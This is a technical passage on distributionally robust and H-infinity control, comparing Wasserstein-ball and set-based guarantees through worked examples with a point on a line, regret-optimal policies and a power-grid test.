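A set-based guarantee needs limits on the disturbance instead of a distribution. The most reliable limits are physical. If a robot arm's model assumes an empty gripper and the gripper can hold at most 2 kg, the unmodelled weight is at most about 20 newtons, whatever the policy does and however often the gripper is full. But such a limit covers only the mechanism it describes, and a collision, for example, can exert a much larger force.

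Wind and friction may have no useful physical limit, in which case the engineer has to rely on records. The simplest W contains every gust up to the largest on record. If the recorded gusts and the next one are interchangeable, so that any of them is equally likely to be the largest, the next gust exceeds all N recorded gusts with probability at most 1/(N + 1), or 1% for N = 99.

That figure is for one gust, but a set-based guarantee requires every gust in an episode to stay in W. In an episode of 100 steps, a 1% chance of violation at each step could make at least one violation quite likely. Counting whole episodes is better. If the engineer records 99 episodes and the largest gust in any of them is c, the next episode contains a gust larger than c with probability at most 1%, however strongly the gusts within an episode depend on one another.

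With k = ½ and a start at zero, the guarantee is now that, with probability at least 99%, every step of the next episode has a cost of at most 5c². The probability comes from the claim that the disturbances stay in W, and no later step of the proof can remove it.

This 99% is an average over possible records as well as future episodes, so an engineer with an unusually calm record has less protection. A stronger guarantee takes more data. After 299 recorded episodes, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of future episodes will stay within the largest recorded gust, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%.

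The scenario approach extends this calculation to sets with several adjustable numbers. A box in ten dimensions has 20 such numbers, an upper and a lower limit for each component. About 2,800 independent samples are needed to be 95% confident that the smallest box around them contains at least 99% of future disturbances. This requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of limits, far more slowly than the requirement for a Wasserstein radius. The box is easier to estimate because it does not describe how the disturbances are distributed inside it, or how large they can be in the remaining 1% of cases.

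Conformal and scenario methods assume that future disturbances come from the same source as the recorded ones, so, like the concentration radius, they don't account for real shift. A windier season, for example, invalidates the 99% guarantee. Engineers often enlarge the set by a safety factor, which is an assumption about shift, like an assumed s.

A change of policy can also invalidate it, because the model error in w depends on the state. In the earlier example with gusts up to 0.8, records made with k = ½ never contain a disturbance above 1, but k = 0.2 allows disturbances up to 1.6. Fitting w against x separates the model error from the gusts and recovers the state-dependent set |w| ≤ 0.8 + 0.1|x|.

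For a nonlinear model error, a Lipschitz constant can bound the error between measurements. Suppose the error changes by at most 0.1 per unit of x, and the measured states are 0.5 apart. Between two measurements, the error is at most 0.025 above the value at the nearer one. Outside the measured range, this margin grows with distance from the last measurement. If the records stop at x = 2 and a weaker policy lets the state reach 8, the margin there is 0.6. Someone also has to justify the Lipschitz constant, since a finite number of measurements cannot rule out a sharp change between them.

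Prior knowledge of this kind can also tighten a Wasserstein guarantee, as it did when the ball was restricted to distributions on W. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) shows how to solve robust decision processes whose sets of distributions are defined by both distance from the data and known limits or moments.

### Choosing the distance

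The radius is meaningful only once the distance between two disturbances is defined. For forces, the Euclidean distance is a natural choice, because similar forces have similar effects. With k = ½ on the line, two gust sequences that differ by at most 0.1 at every step produce states that differ by at most 0.2, if both start from the same place. If the disturbance includes a force in newtons and a torque in newton-metres, the plain Euclidean distance gives both the same weight, although a torque of 1 N·m is enough to flip a small drone that a force of 1 N would hardly affect. Dividing each component by the size that causes a given amount of harm fixes this.

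Euclidean distance between images is much less closely related to harm. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image by 10. Removing a pedestrian who occupies 50 pixels and differs from the background by 0.5 moves it by only about 3.5. A ball large enough to allow for slightly brighter images therefore also includes scenes from which the pedestrian has vanished, and no driving policy can have a good worst case over that ball. The concentration bound is also impractical in this many dimensions, because with 10,000 pixels it requires 2^10,000 times as many samples to halve the radius.

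Ramani proves the same kinds of guarantee for any distance between distributions that meets two conditions. Distributions that are close in that distance must also be close in the usual statistical sense, and the distribution of the samples must approach the true distribution at a known rate. The total variation distance meets the second condition if the disturbance takes finitely many values, but not if the disturbance is continuous. In the continuous case, the distance between the true distribution and that of any finite set of samples is always 1, and a ball of radius 1 contains every distribution.

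For cameras, engineers can compare images by the features that a neural network extracts from them. This reduces the dimension, and if the features are good, a change of brightness moves an image only a short distance while removing a pedestrian moves it far. But the guarantee then depends on the network. If the network maps a street with a pedestrian and an empty street to the same features, the distance between them is zero, and even a ball of radius zero that contains one also contains the other.

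An alternative is to place the ball around a few physical parameters of the environment, such as mass, friction and wind strength. With three parameters, halving an order-2 radius takes 16 times as much data. An engineer can also judge whether a 10% change in mass is plausible. However, this approach assumes that deployment differs from training only in those parameters.

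## Disturbances that act over many time steps

A gust of +1 does more harm to a point 2 units to the right of its target than to one 2 units to the left. When a gust arrives at every step, its effect depends on the state, which depends on earlier gusts and the policy's earlier actions. A Bellman equation handles this by working backwards from the end of the run, one step at a time.

### The robust Bellman equation

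Take the point on a line with the policy k = ½, and let V_n(x) be the highest total cost over the next n steps from state x, with V_0 = 0. For gusts in the admissible set W = [−1, 1],

V_n(x) = 1.25 x² + max over w in W of V_{n−1}(x/2 + w)

For an order-2 Wasserstein ball around the training coin, a distribution Q replaces the single gust:

V_n(x) = 1.25 x² + sup over Q in the ball of E_Q[ V_{n−1}(x/2 + w) ]

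To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, we replace x/2 with x + u and the step cost with x² + u², then minimize the right-hand side over u. If the run never ends, we multiply V on the right by a discount factor α.

With two steps left and a ball of radius ½, the worst-case distribution at x = 0 is the stretched coin from before, with gusts of ±1.5. At x = 2, a gust of −1 brings the point to its target and a gust of +1 leaves it at 2. The worst case there keeps the −1 gust and strengthens the other to about 1.71. An opponent who sees the state therefore picks a distribution that depends on it.

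The earlier bound of 3.75 on the long-run average cost per step assumed that every gust came from the same distribution. The bound is higher if the opponent can choose the distribution again at each step. Let M be the long-run average of x². From state x, the root-mean-square of the next state is at most √(x²/4 + 1) + ½, so √M ≤ √(M/4 + 1) + ½. This gives M ≤ 3.49 and an average cost of at most 4.36. An opponent who follows the two-step strategy above at every step reaches about 4.3.

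A solution of the equation is a certificate, and so is any function V ≥ 0 that satisfies the inequality

V(x) ≥ (cost of the step) + α E_Q[ V(next state) ] for every x and every Q in the ball

If the true distribution of each gust, given the past, lies in the ball, then repeatedly substituting the inequality for the V on its right-hand side shows that V(x(0)) is at least the expected discounted cost of the whole run. The dissipation inequality for the l2 gain is similar, but it subtracts γ² w² from the cost at each step and puts no limit on w.

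Yang solves the Wasserstein equation by starting with any V, computing the right-hand side to get a new V, and repeating. Each round multiplies the error by at most a fixed factor, which is α when costs are bounded. With α = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to below 1% of its initial size. In each round, the duality theorem replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number for each state and action.

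The two equations are identical if the ball is replaced with the set of all distributions on W. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* points out that this depends on the order of moves. Suppose u and w can each be −1 or +1 and the policy's loss is u × w. A policy that sees the disturbance w before acting can always choose u = −w, for a loss of −1. If the policy sees only the distribution of w, the opponent can make −1 and +1 equally likely, and the average loss is 0.

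### Choices that must not constrain each other

Both equations assume that the opponent's choice in one state at one step doesn't restrict its choices in other states or at other steps. Sets with this property are called rectangular. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui et al., 2026) describes rectangularity as the structural condition that makes dynamic programming possible. The sets W = [−1, 1] and "within ½ of the coin" are rectangular if they apply separately at every step.

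Many real uncertainties persist over many time steps. Suppose a robot crosses a courtyard eastwards and then returns. A headwind adds 1 to the cost of a leg, a tailwind subtracts 1, and the wind blows in the same direction all day. The effects cancel, so the total extra cost is 0 whichever way the wind blows. But the Bellman equation allows the wind to turn between the legs, so its worst case is a headwind both times, with an extra cost of 2.

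This is still a valid upper bound, since it covers more environments than can occur, but it can lead to a poor choice of policy. If a sheltered route adds a cost of 0.5 per leg, the policy chosen with the equation takes that route, at a total extra cost of 1, even though the open courtyard would have added nothing.

The best policy may also need a memory. After the first leg, the robot knows the direction of the wind. If it had a tailwind, it can return by the sheltered route and finish with a total of −0.5. A policy that sees only the robot's position can't do this. Adding the missing information to the state, here the wind direction, solves the problem. For a limit on total disturbance energy, the state needs to include the energy the opponent has left. For an unknown mass or friction coefficient, it needs to include everything the policy has learned about that coefficient. This can make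 the state very large, so engineers often accept the looser bound instead.

### A ball at each step or one ball for the whole run

One can also draw a single Wasserstein ball around the distribution of the whole disturbance sequence. For a run of 100 steps, the disturbance is one vector with 100 components. If each step has an order-2 ball of radius 0.1, the squared movements add up to at most 100 × 0.1² = 1, so the corresponding ball for the sequence has radius 1. In general, a radius of r per step corresponds to a radius of r√T for a sequence of T steps.

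The matching ball contains everything that a stage-wise opponent can do with 0.1 per step, but it also contains much more:

- a certain shift of size 1 at a single step, with no shift at the other 99
- a shift of size 10 at a single step, in 1% of episodes
- a shift of size 10 at every step, in one episode out of 10,000

None of these satisfies the per-step limit. In the last case, an opponent who decides at the start of the episode whether to attack stays within the total budget. But once the attack has begun, each gust is certain to be 10 away from its nominal value, which is 100 times the stage-wise radius.

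With k = ½, shifts of 0.1 per step can move the point's average position by at most 0.2. With the sequence ball, the opponent can concentrate its budget just before a chosen step and move the average position at that step by 1.15. This difference matters a lot if the point must never touch a wall, and less for the average cost over the run.

A smaller sequence ball can exclude some disturbances that the stage-wise ball allows while allowing others that the stage-wise ball excludes. With radius 0.5, it allows a shift of 0.5 at a single step but excludes a steady shift of 0.1, whose Euclidean norm over 100 steps is 1. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* proves the general result for a discounted budget in continuous time. If the total budget is large enough, the class of disturbances limited by that budget contains the class limited at each moment. Below that threshold,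 neither class contains the other.

A sequence ball isn't rectangular, because budget used at one step is unavailable at the next. The Bellman equations above therefore don't apply to it directly. Its radius is also much harder to set from data. If the gusts are independent and follow the same distribution, each recorded step is a sample for the stage-wise ball. For the sequence ball, each sample is a whole episode with 100 components, and halving the radius under the concentration bound takes 2^100 times as many episodes.

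### Gusts that depend on earlier gusts

Much of the work on distributionally robust control assumes that disturbances are independent in time. *Infinite-Horizon Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control* (Kargin, Hajar and colleagues, 2024) lists seven earlier papers that do so, including Yang's, and drops the assumption by using a ball of distributions over the whole disturbance sequence.

Yang and Ramani both assume that the true disturbances are independent draws from one distribution, which lets them compute the ball's radius from samples. But their bounds also hold for dependent gusts, as long as each gust's distribution, given the past, stays in the ball, because both let the opponent choose its distribution after seeing the history.

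The condition "given the past" can exclude a sequence even when each gust on its own is a fair coin flip, as in the earlier example where every gust after the first has the same sign as the state. Given the past, the next gust in that example is certain, so its distribution is at distance √2 from the fair coin flip. A stage-wise ball of radius ½ therefore excludes the sequence. The matching sequence ball for 100 steps, which has radius 5, also excludes it, since the sequence is about 13.6 away from independent coin flips.

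The sequence ball does cover milder correlations. For the policy k = ½ and an order-2 radius of ½ per step, the worst long-run averages are:

| What the opponent chooses | Highest average cost per step |
|---|---|
| One distribution, from which all gusts come independently | 3.75 |
| A distribution at each step, after seeing the state | about 4.3 |
| A distribution for the whole sequence, within ½√T of independent coin flips | 4.81 |

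The opponent in the last row gains by making successive gusts similar, because this closed loop responds most strongly to a steady push. Kargin and colleagues find the same pattern in an aircraft model with four state variables. At a radius of 0.01, the worst-case disturbance is almost uncorrelated in time, like the nominal one, and it becomes more correlated as the radius grows.

They design policies to minimise regret, the excess cost over a policy that knows all future disturbances. As the radius tends to infinity, their policy approaches the set-based policy that minimises worst-case regret over all disturbances of bounded energy.

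Set-based guarantees never needed independence, since they already cover every sequence of gusts in W.

### Disturbances that depend on the policy

Model error combines the two difficulties because it depends on the state, and the state depends on the policy. In the earlier example, the model omits a 0.1x term, so the disturbance is w = 0.1x + g. If the outside force g follows the training coin distribution, then in state x the distribution of w is the coin distribution shifted by 0.1x. The Wasserstein distance between the two is 0.1|x| for every order.

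With k = ½, the state stays between −2.5 and 2.5, so a stage-wise ball of radius 0.25 around the coin's distribution is large enough. With k = 0.2, the state can approach 10, so the ball would need a radius of 1.

The logged disturbances may not reveal the problem. Under k = 0.2, the distribution of w over a long run is within order-2 Wasserstein distance 0.23 of the coin. An engineer might therefore use a ball of that radius, assume independent gusts, and calculate that the average of x² can be at most about 4.4. The true average is 5.26, because the error always pushes the point further in the direction it is already displaced, and the pooled distribution doesn't record this.

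A sequence ball does better here. The squared model errors average 0.23² per step, so a ball of radius 0.23√T around the sequence of coin flips contains the true distribution, including its correlations. Kargin and colleagues suggest including model errors in the disturbances this way, and say it works particularly well when the errors are relatively small.

But calculating the 0.23 required knowing how large x gets under k = 0.2 in the true system, which is what the bound was supposed to establish. The argument used in the small-gain theorem avoids this circularity. Let X be the root-mean-square of the state. X would be 1.67 without model error. The model error acts as a disturbance with root-mean-square 0.1 X, and a disturbance can add at most 5 times its own root-mean-square to X. So X ≤ 1.67 + 5 × 0.1 X, which gives X ≤ 3.33. The true value is 2.29.

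If the state is observable, it is better to put the ball around the transition model. For each state x and action u, the model predicts a distribution of the next state, and the ball contains all distributions within some distance of that prediction. The true next-state distribution is the predicted one shifted by 0.1x, whichever policy chose u, so a radius of 0.1|x| covers the model error for every policy. The Bellman equation remains valid because the balls at different states don't constrain each other.

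For k = ½, the options compare as follows:

| Uncertainty set | Bound on the average cost per step |
|---|---|
| Radius 0.25 in every state | 2.81 |
| Radius 0.1\|x\| in state x | 2.23 |
| True system, for comparison | 1.95 |

The first bound is looser because it lets the opponent shift the gust by 0.25 even when the point is at its target and the model has no error. This bound also holds only if the state stays within ±2.5. Hafsi and colleagues use a single radius for all states and actions, on a bounded state space, but they prove their Bellman recursion for sets that may vary with the state and action.

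This approach requires the model error to depend only on the current state and action, apart from fresh noise. If a motor weakens as it heats up and the state doesn't include its temperature, the distribution of the next state also depends on how hard the motor has been working. An engineer has to add the temperature to the state or choose a radius large enough for the motor at its hottest. The centre and radius also have to be right at states missing from the training data, since a new policy may visit them.

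### Improving a policy against a moving worst case

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in small updates that raise its average reward. With a Wasserstein ball, the worst-case transition distributions depend on the policy, so each update changes the environment in which the next one must improve the policy. Hafsi and colleagues derive the gradient for problems with a fixed number of time steps and a ball around the transition distribution at every state and action.

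If the worst case is unique, the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with the current worst-case transitions held fixed. At the worst case, no small change of distribution within the ball can lower the reward further to first order, so moving the distribution along with the policy has no first-order effect.

If several distributions tie for worst, a slight change in the policy can switch which one is worst, so the worst-case reward may have no single gradient. Its rate of improvement in a given direction is then the smallest rate across the tied distributions. For finitely many states and actions, Hafsi and colleagues give a method that uses this rule and never lowers the worst-case reward. It converges to policies that no small change can improve to first order, though a better policy may exist elsewhere. They also describe a version with function approximation for larger problems,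 but do not prove that it converges.

They test the method on a betting game with known answers. The state is the number of heads in the last ten coin tosses, and the policy bets that the next ten will give more heads or fewer, or abstains. A correct bet pays 1, and a wrong bet or a tie costs 1. Without a ball, the policy bets in every state except 5. The states in which it abstains grow with the radius:

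| Radius | States in which the policy abstains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 to 7 |
| 1 | 2 to 8 |
| 2 | all |

The result for two heads and radius 1 is easy to check for the last bet with an order-1 Wasserstein ball. For a fair coin, the next ten tosses give more than two heads 95% of the time, so the expected reward of betting on "more" is 0.89. The worst-case distribution in the ball changes outcomes of three heads, four heads and some of five heads to two. This lowers the probability of winning to 47% and the expected reward to −0.07, so abstaining is better.

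In simulations with 100,000 rounds, policies trained with larger radii earned less when the coin was close to the one assumed in training, but did better in the worst case over a range of biased coins. The policy for radius 2 never bets, so it earns 0 with any coin. The simulated coin has the same bias in every state, while the balls let the bias differ from state to state, so the guarantee covers more cases than the simulations test.

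### When the time steps become very short

So far the time step has been fixed. Suppose instead the policy acts every Δ seconds and a gust w moves the point by Δ × w, so x(t+1) = x(t) + Δ (u(t) + w(t)). With k = ½ and the training coin, the long-run average of x² is 1.33 for Δ = 1 but only 0.01 for Δ = 0.01, because a hundred small gusts per second largely cancel. A steady push of ½ doesn't cancel, so it holds the point 1 unit from its target for any Δ.

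*Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* proves that, as the time step Δ tends to zero, the values of the stage-wise Bellman equation approach those of a game in which only the average effect of the disturbance matters. In one test with 15 distributions, the largest gap between the two sets of values fell from 0.12 at Δ = 0.4 to 0.006 at Δ = 0.025.

If the disturbance enters linearly, as it does for the point on a line, its average effect depends only on its mean. The distributions in a Wasserstein ball of radius r can have any mean within r of the nominal mean, and no others. Choosing a distribution from the ball is therefore equivalent to choosing a push of size at most r, so the Wasserstein guarantee is the same as a set-based one.

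This explains the earlier example in which an opponent with radius r cuts the controller's strength from 1 to 1 − r. The opponent's best response is a steady push of r against the policy's push. When r is above 1, the opponent can drive the point away from its target.

If the disturbance enters nonlinearly, a uniform shift is no longer the worst case. In another test, the point moves at speed u + tanh(w), where tanh levels off for strong gusts, and the Wasserstein ball has order 2 and radius 0.5. Under a uniform shift, the point can still return to its target at a speed of 0.191. In the true worst case, the 70% of samples that are already strong shift very little, because strengthening them further has little effect, and the return speed falls to 0.141.

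The limit applies to gusts whose effect per step shrinks in proportion to Δ. If the effect shrinks only in proportion to √Δ, as in standard models of continuous random noise, the variance remains and the limit is a different equation.

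## The linear-quadratic case, where both can be computed

Most examples so far have used the policy k = ½, chosen for convenience. When the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, an engineer can instead compute the best policy for each kind of guarantee. Kim and Yang proved in *Distributional robustness in minimax linear quadratic control with Wasserstein distance* that both policies come from one equation, which engineers already used for H-infinity design.

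### An opponent who pays for distance

In Kim and Yang's game, the opponent sees the state at every step and may pick any distribution of gusts. The policy is chosen to minimise the average cost minus a penalty, and the opponent tries to maximise the same quantity. The penalty is λ times the squared order-2 Wasserstein distance between the opponent's distribution and the empirical distribution of the samples.

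Take the point on a line, and suppose that the cost from the next step onwards, against the best opponent, is P x² plus a constant. From state x the policy applies u, and a sampled gust ŵ would take the point to y = x + u + ŵ. By the duality theorem, the opponent can treat each sample separately. Moving one by a distance d earns

P (y + d)² − λ d²

If λ > P, this expression has a single maximum at d = P y/(λ − P), where it equals S y², with S = λP/(λ − P). The opponent's only effect is then to raise the penalty for landing at y from P y² to S y². If λ < P, the opponent gains without limit by moving gusts ever farther.

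Now average over samples with mean zero and variance v. The average of S y² is S (x + u)² + S v. Since S v does not depend on u, the policy only has to minimise u² + S (x + u)². The minimum is at u = −k x with k = S/(1 + S), and the total cost is then x² + k x² + S v. This has the form we assumed, provided that P = 1 + k, or written out:

P = 1 + P / (1 + P (1 − 1/λ))

The H-infinity opponent picks a single push w instead of a distribution and incurs a penalty of λ w². The same calculation with ŵ = 0 gives the same P and k, but without the constant S v. As λ grows, the penalty makes the opponent move gusts less, so S approaches P and k approaches the ordinary stochastic optimum. Engineers call that policy LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian), although its k is the same for any noise with mean zero and finite variance.

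With several state variables the system is x(t+1) = A x + B u + Ξ w, the step cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, and P is a matrix that solves

P = Q + Aᵀ (I + P Φ)⁻¹ P A, where Φ = B R⁻¹ Bᵀ − (1/λ) Ξ Ξᵀ

This is a Riccati equation, which can be solved by starting from P = 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. On the line with λ = 5.5, this gives 1, 1.55, 1.683, 1.708 and 1.712, which converge to 1.713. In a run of fixed length, the optimal policy uses these values in reverse order, so it differs noticeably from the steady policy only in the last few steps. Control theorists call this pattern a turnpike. *Mean-covariance turnpikes in Wasserstein distributionally robust linear-quadratic control* (2026) analyses it for the penalised problem, using the same matrix Φ.

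### Conditions

For a run of fixed length, the solution requires only that λ exceed the largest eigenvalue of Ξᵀ P Ξ at every step, the matrix form of the condition λ > P. For an unlimited run, Kim and Yang add three conditions: the control must be able to stabilise the system with Φ in place of B R⁻¹ Bᵀ, every kind of motion must eventually affect the cost, and Φ must have no negative eigenvalue.

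The condition on the eigenvalues of Φ can fail however large λ is. One example is a cart whose motor changes only its speed, while slipping wheels also shift its position directly. Along the position axis the term B R⁻¹ Bᵀ is zero, so Φ is negative there at every finite λ. Kim and Yang state that any large enough λ satisfies the condition, but this is true only if disturbances act only in directions in which the control can also act. Standard H-infinity theory does not need the condition, so the equation may still have the right solution for the cart, but Kim and Yang's proof does not cover it.

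Full equality also requires samples with mean zero. *Minimax control of ambiguous linear stochastic systems using the Wasserstein metric*, a shorter version of the same work, assumes this throughout, and the two solutions there differ only in the constant.

### Three policies for the point on a line

With A, B, Ξ, Q and R all equal to 1, the equation rearranges to

P² − P = λ/(λ − 1), with k = P − 1

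**Stochastic optimum.** As λ tends to infinity, P² − P = 1, so P = 1.618 and k = 0.618.

The H-infinity optimum gives the best possible guarantee by using the smallest λ that keeps the opponent's gains finite. At that limit P = λ, so λ² − λ = λ/(λ − 1), which gives λ = 2, P = 2 and k = 1.

For an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius r at every step, the duality theorem bounds the average cost per step by λ r² + S v. With r = ½ and v = 1, the bound is 4.14 for λ = 4, 3.86 for λ = 5.5 and 4.13 for λ = 8. The bound is smallest near λ = 5.5, where P = 1.713, S = 2.49 and k = 0.71.

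The next table compares them with k = ½. The argument that gave 4.36 for k = ½ also gives the other policies' values in the ball column.

| Policy | k | Average cost with unit-variance noise | Squared l2 gain | Bound over the ball of radius ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 0.5 | 1.67 | 5 | 4.36 |
| Stochastic optimum | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.618 | 3.95 |
| Best for the ball | 0.71 | 1.64 | 2.97 | 3.86 |
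| H-infinity optimum | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |

The H-infinity policy has a 24% higher cost than the stochastic optimum under the training noise, and it is the worst of the four policies over the ball. The policy designed for the ball has a 1.6% higher cost under the training noise and an 18% lower squared gain. But its bound over the ball is only 2% better than that of the stochastic optimum, so designing for the training noise alone would have lost very little here.

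The radius determines how far the policy moves from one optimum towards the other:

| Radius per step | Best λ | k | Average cost with unit-variance noise | Bound over the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.62 |
| 0.1 | 19.5 | 0.64 | 1.620 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.71 | 1.64 | 3.86 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.77 | 1.68 | 7.10 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 236 |

If the samples have mean zero, they affect k only when the engineer uses them to choose λ. If the training gusts are ±2 instead of ±1, a radius of ½ is smaller relative to the gusts, and the best k falls from 0.71 to 0.67.

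### What still differs

For the H-infinity opponent, λ multiplies the energy of the disturbance, and the guarantee doesn't cover noise. The Wasserstein bound has an additional term, S v, which accounts for the noise present in training. This term is infinite at λ = 2, the weight that gives the H-infinity policy its best gain, so that weight gives no distributional bound. We can still certify the policy with another weight, because the weight used for certification doesn't have to match the one used for design. For k = 1, the bound λ/4 + 2λ/(λ − 2) is lowest at λ = 6, where it equals the 4.5 in the table.

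**The offset.** Suppose the samples have a mean of 0.2. The stochastic optimum subtracts a constant 0.2 to cancel it. With λ = 5.5, the robust policy subtracts 0.244, the mean gust the opponent would choose when the point is at its target. The H-infinity policy has no offset because it measures every disturbance from zero. With the same k, a steady push of 0.2 therefore leaves the point 0.28 from its target.

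In H-infinity design, the engineer looks for the smallest workable λ, which can be found by bisection. In the Wasserstein design, the engineer chooses λ to minimise λ r² + S v, a convex problem in one variable that requires a value for the radius r.

The penalty limits the opponent's squared distance only on average, while a ball limits the distance at every step. With λ = 5.5 and the point at its target, the opponent stretches the coin to ±1.45, a distance of 0.45. At x = 2 it also adds a push of 0.26, exactly the H-infinity opponent's choice, which brings the distance to 0.52. The squared distances average about ¼ over a long run, matching a radius of ½, but the opponent exceeds that radius when the point is far out. The bound of 3.86 is therefore exact for an opponent limited on average and slightly pessimistic for one limited to ½ at every step. Hafsi and colleagues, who include a linear-quadratic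 problem among their tests, accordingly describe the Riccati solution as a related conservative reference rather than an exact benchmark for the ball. Solving the ball problem takes dynamic programming over the whole state space, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows.

A cost bound of λ times the disturbance energy means an l2 gain of at most √λ. Kim and Yang use the ratio of cost to energy in their H-infinity game, but in Proposition 7 they bound the gain by λ instead. For λ above 1 their bound is true but loose. At λ = 5.5 the correct bound is 2.35, and the policy's actual gain is 1.72. For λ below 1 their bound can be false. If we express costs in a unit 100 times larger, each step costs 0.01 (x² + u²), and a weight of 0.021 gives a policy with k = 0.97 and a gain of 0.144. This is just under √0.021 but almost seven times 0.021.

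### A test on a power grid

Kim and Yang tested the method on the IEEE 39-bus system, the same power grid as in their radius experiment. It is a standard model of the New England grid, with 39 connection points, 46 lines and 10 generators. The 20 state components are the deviations of each generator's rotor angle and frequency from their normal values. The policy adjusts the power injected at each generator every 0.1 seconds, and the disturbances are errors in that power, so the troublesome condition on Φ holds for any λ of at least 1.

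They set the frequency deviation of generator 10 to 1 and gave both designs ten disturbance samples, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.1 in each component. They then simulated 15 seconds of operation 1,000 times, with disturbances from the worst-case distribution for a radius of 0.5. Settling time is how long a generator's mean frequency deviation takes to fall below 0.03 and stay there.

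| | LQG | Minimax policy |
|---|---|---|
| Generator 10 | 7.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Generator 1 (largest improvement) | 4.8 s | 1.9 s |
| Generator 8 (smallest improvement) | 4.1 s | 3.7 s |
| Average of all ten | 4.8 s | 3.1 s |

The minimax policy also brought the average state to zero, while LQG did not, because the opponent's mean gust is larger than the one LQG compensates for.

I would not read much into the size of these gains.

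This test uses the opponent that the minimax policy was designed to face. Kim and Yang's own reliability experiment suggested a radius of about 0.003, over a hundred times smaller than the 0.5 used here, and the minimax policy's advantage over LQG vanishes as the radius shrinks. Control energy also rises with the radius, so settling faster takes more energy even when the disturbances are ordinary.

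### Regret instead of cost

A policy that minimises worst-case cost is tuned to the distributions under which every policy does badly. Some researchers instead minimise worst-case regret against a clairvoyant policy.

Al Taha, Yan and Bitar (2023), in *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Regret Optimal Control using the Wasserstein Distance*, show the difference with a single step on the line. The starting position x₀ and the gust both have mean zero and variance 1, but their correlation ρ is unknown. If the cost is the squared final position plus u², the candidates compare as follows:

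| Policy | Cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant | 1 + ρ | 0 |
| u = −x₀ (lowest worst-case cost) | 2 | 1 − ρ |
| u = −½ x₀ (lowest worst-case regret) | 1.5 + ρ | ½ |

The cost of the cost-based policy never exceeds 2, while that of the regret-based policy can reach 2.5. But the regret-based policy has the lower cost whenever ρ is below ½, and when the gust exactly opposes the starting position, its cost is 0.5, compared with 2 for the cost-based policy.

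They also compared the two designs on the point on a line over ten steps, with a Wasserstein ball around 50 sampled disturbance sequences. When the true gusts had mean zero, the regret-based policy had the lower average cost at every nonzero radius they tried. When the gusts had mean 1, its average cost was lower at small radii and higher at large ones. The two designs coincide at a radius of zero because the clairvoyant policy's cost doesn't depend on the policy being designed.

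Their method solves a semidefinite program that grows with the length of the run. Kargin, Hajar and colleagues (2023) removed that limit in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control in the Infinite-Horizon*, but found that the optimal policy can't be written as a controller with any fixed number of internal variables, because the opponent may correlate gusts over time. Kim and Yang's policy, by contrast, needs only the current state.

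Approximations of the optimal policy work well if they have enough memory. In the later paper that tested an aircraft model, Kargin and colleagues approximated the spectrum of the worst-case disturbance by ratios of polynomials and built ordinary controllers from these ratios. At a radius of 1, the worst-case regret was 302 for the optimal policy, 303 for the degree-2 approximation and 33,395 for the degree-1 approximation. The method handles only one disturbance component so far.

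### The price of robustness

A robust policy has a higher average cost than necessary if the shift it guards against never occurs. In one dimension with unit-variance noise, a radius of 0.1 per step raises the average cost by 0.1%, a radius of 1 raises it by 4%, and no radius raises it by more than 24%. A small radius adds little because it changes k only slightly, and the cost is flat around its minimum.

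Martin and Belgioioso, in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, bound this price in general. They compare the robust policy with an oracle, the best linear policy for someone who knows the true distribution. Their ball covers the noise of the whole run, including sensor noise, and the robust policy sees only samples. If the ball contains the true distribution, then

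excess cost, as a fraction of the oracle's cost ≤ 2 r (2β + r) / s²

where β is the largest standard deviation of the samples in any direction and s is the smallest true one. For small r the bound grows in proportion to r, and for large r it grows like r². With unit variance in every direction it is 4r + 2r², or 42% at r = 0.1, far above what the point on a line pays.

Guaranteeing a small tolerance takes a lot of data, because the number of samples needed for a small concentration radius r grows like r⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of noise components over the whole run. The test system has two state variables, one sensor and a run of five steps, so d is 15 (the paper counts 14). Halving the tolerance then takes about 2¹⁵, or 33,000, times as many samples.

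Their simulations suggest that this requirement is very pessimistic. With standard Gaussian noise and between 50 and 50,000 samples, the bound on excess cost often held even when the true distribution lay outside the ball. This is because only the covariance of the noise affects the cost, much as in the power-grid example. With 50 or 100 samples, a moderate radius lowered the true cost because it kept the policy from overfitting. With larger datasets, any increase in the radius raised the cost, and additional samples helped less and less.

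### Why the equivalence stops at linear systems

For linear systems, the equivalence means that a controller designed for one guarantee also has the other. An engineer with an existing H-infinity controller and a log of disturbances can bound the controller's average cost over a Wasserstein ball without redesigning it. A policy designed for a Wasserstein ball also has a bound on its l2 gain, which covers steady disturbances far outside that ball.

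Because the cost was quadratic, the opponent's problem had a single peak whose height was the same multiple of y² for every sample, and the noise added only a constant that did not affect the choice of u. Neither fact holds once the future cost has another shape, as it does with a limit on the control, a wall or a neural network in the loop.

The failure is easiest to see when λ is infinite. The H-infinity game then becomes control without any disturbance, and the Wasserstein game becomes control under the training noise. In the linear-quadratic case, both have the same best k, a property known as certainty equivalence. Now suppose there are walls 1.5 units on either side of the target, and touching one costs 10. The point is at 1.4, one step remains, and the cost is otherwise u² plus the square of the final position.

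- Without noise, the best push is −0.7, which leaves the point at 0.7, well clear of the walls.
- With the training coin, that push sends the point to 1.7, through the wall, half of the time, for an average cost of almost 7. A push just stronger than −0.9 avoids the wall and costs about 2.1.

Without the walls, −0.7 would be the best push in both games. The walls make the best policies differ even if the opponent leaves every gust unchanged, and a finite λ does not make the policies the same again. The engineer then has to solve each problem separately, and neither has a Riccati equation to simplify it.

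## Training neural-network policies and testing them under shift
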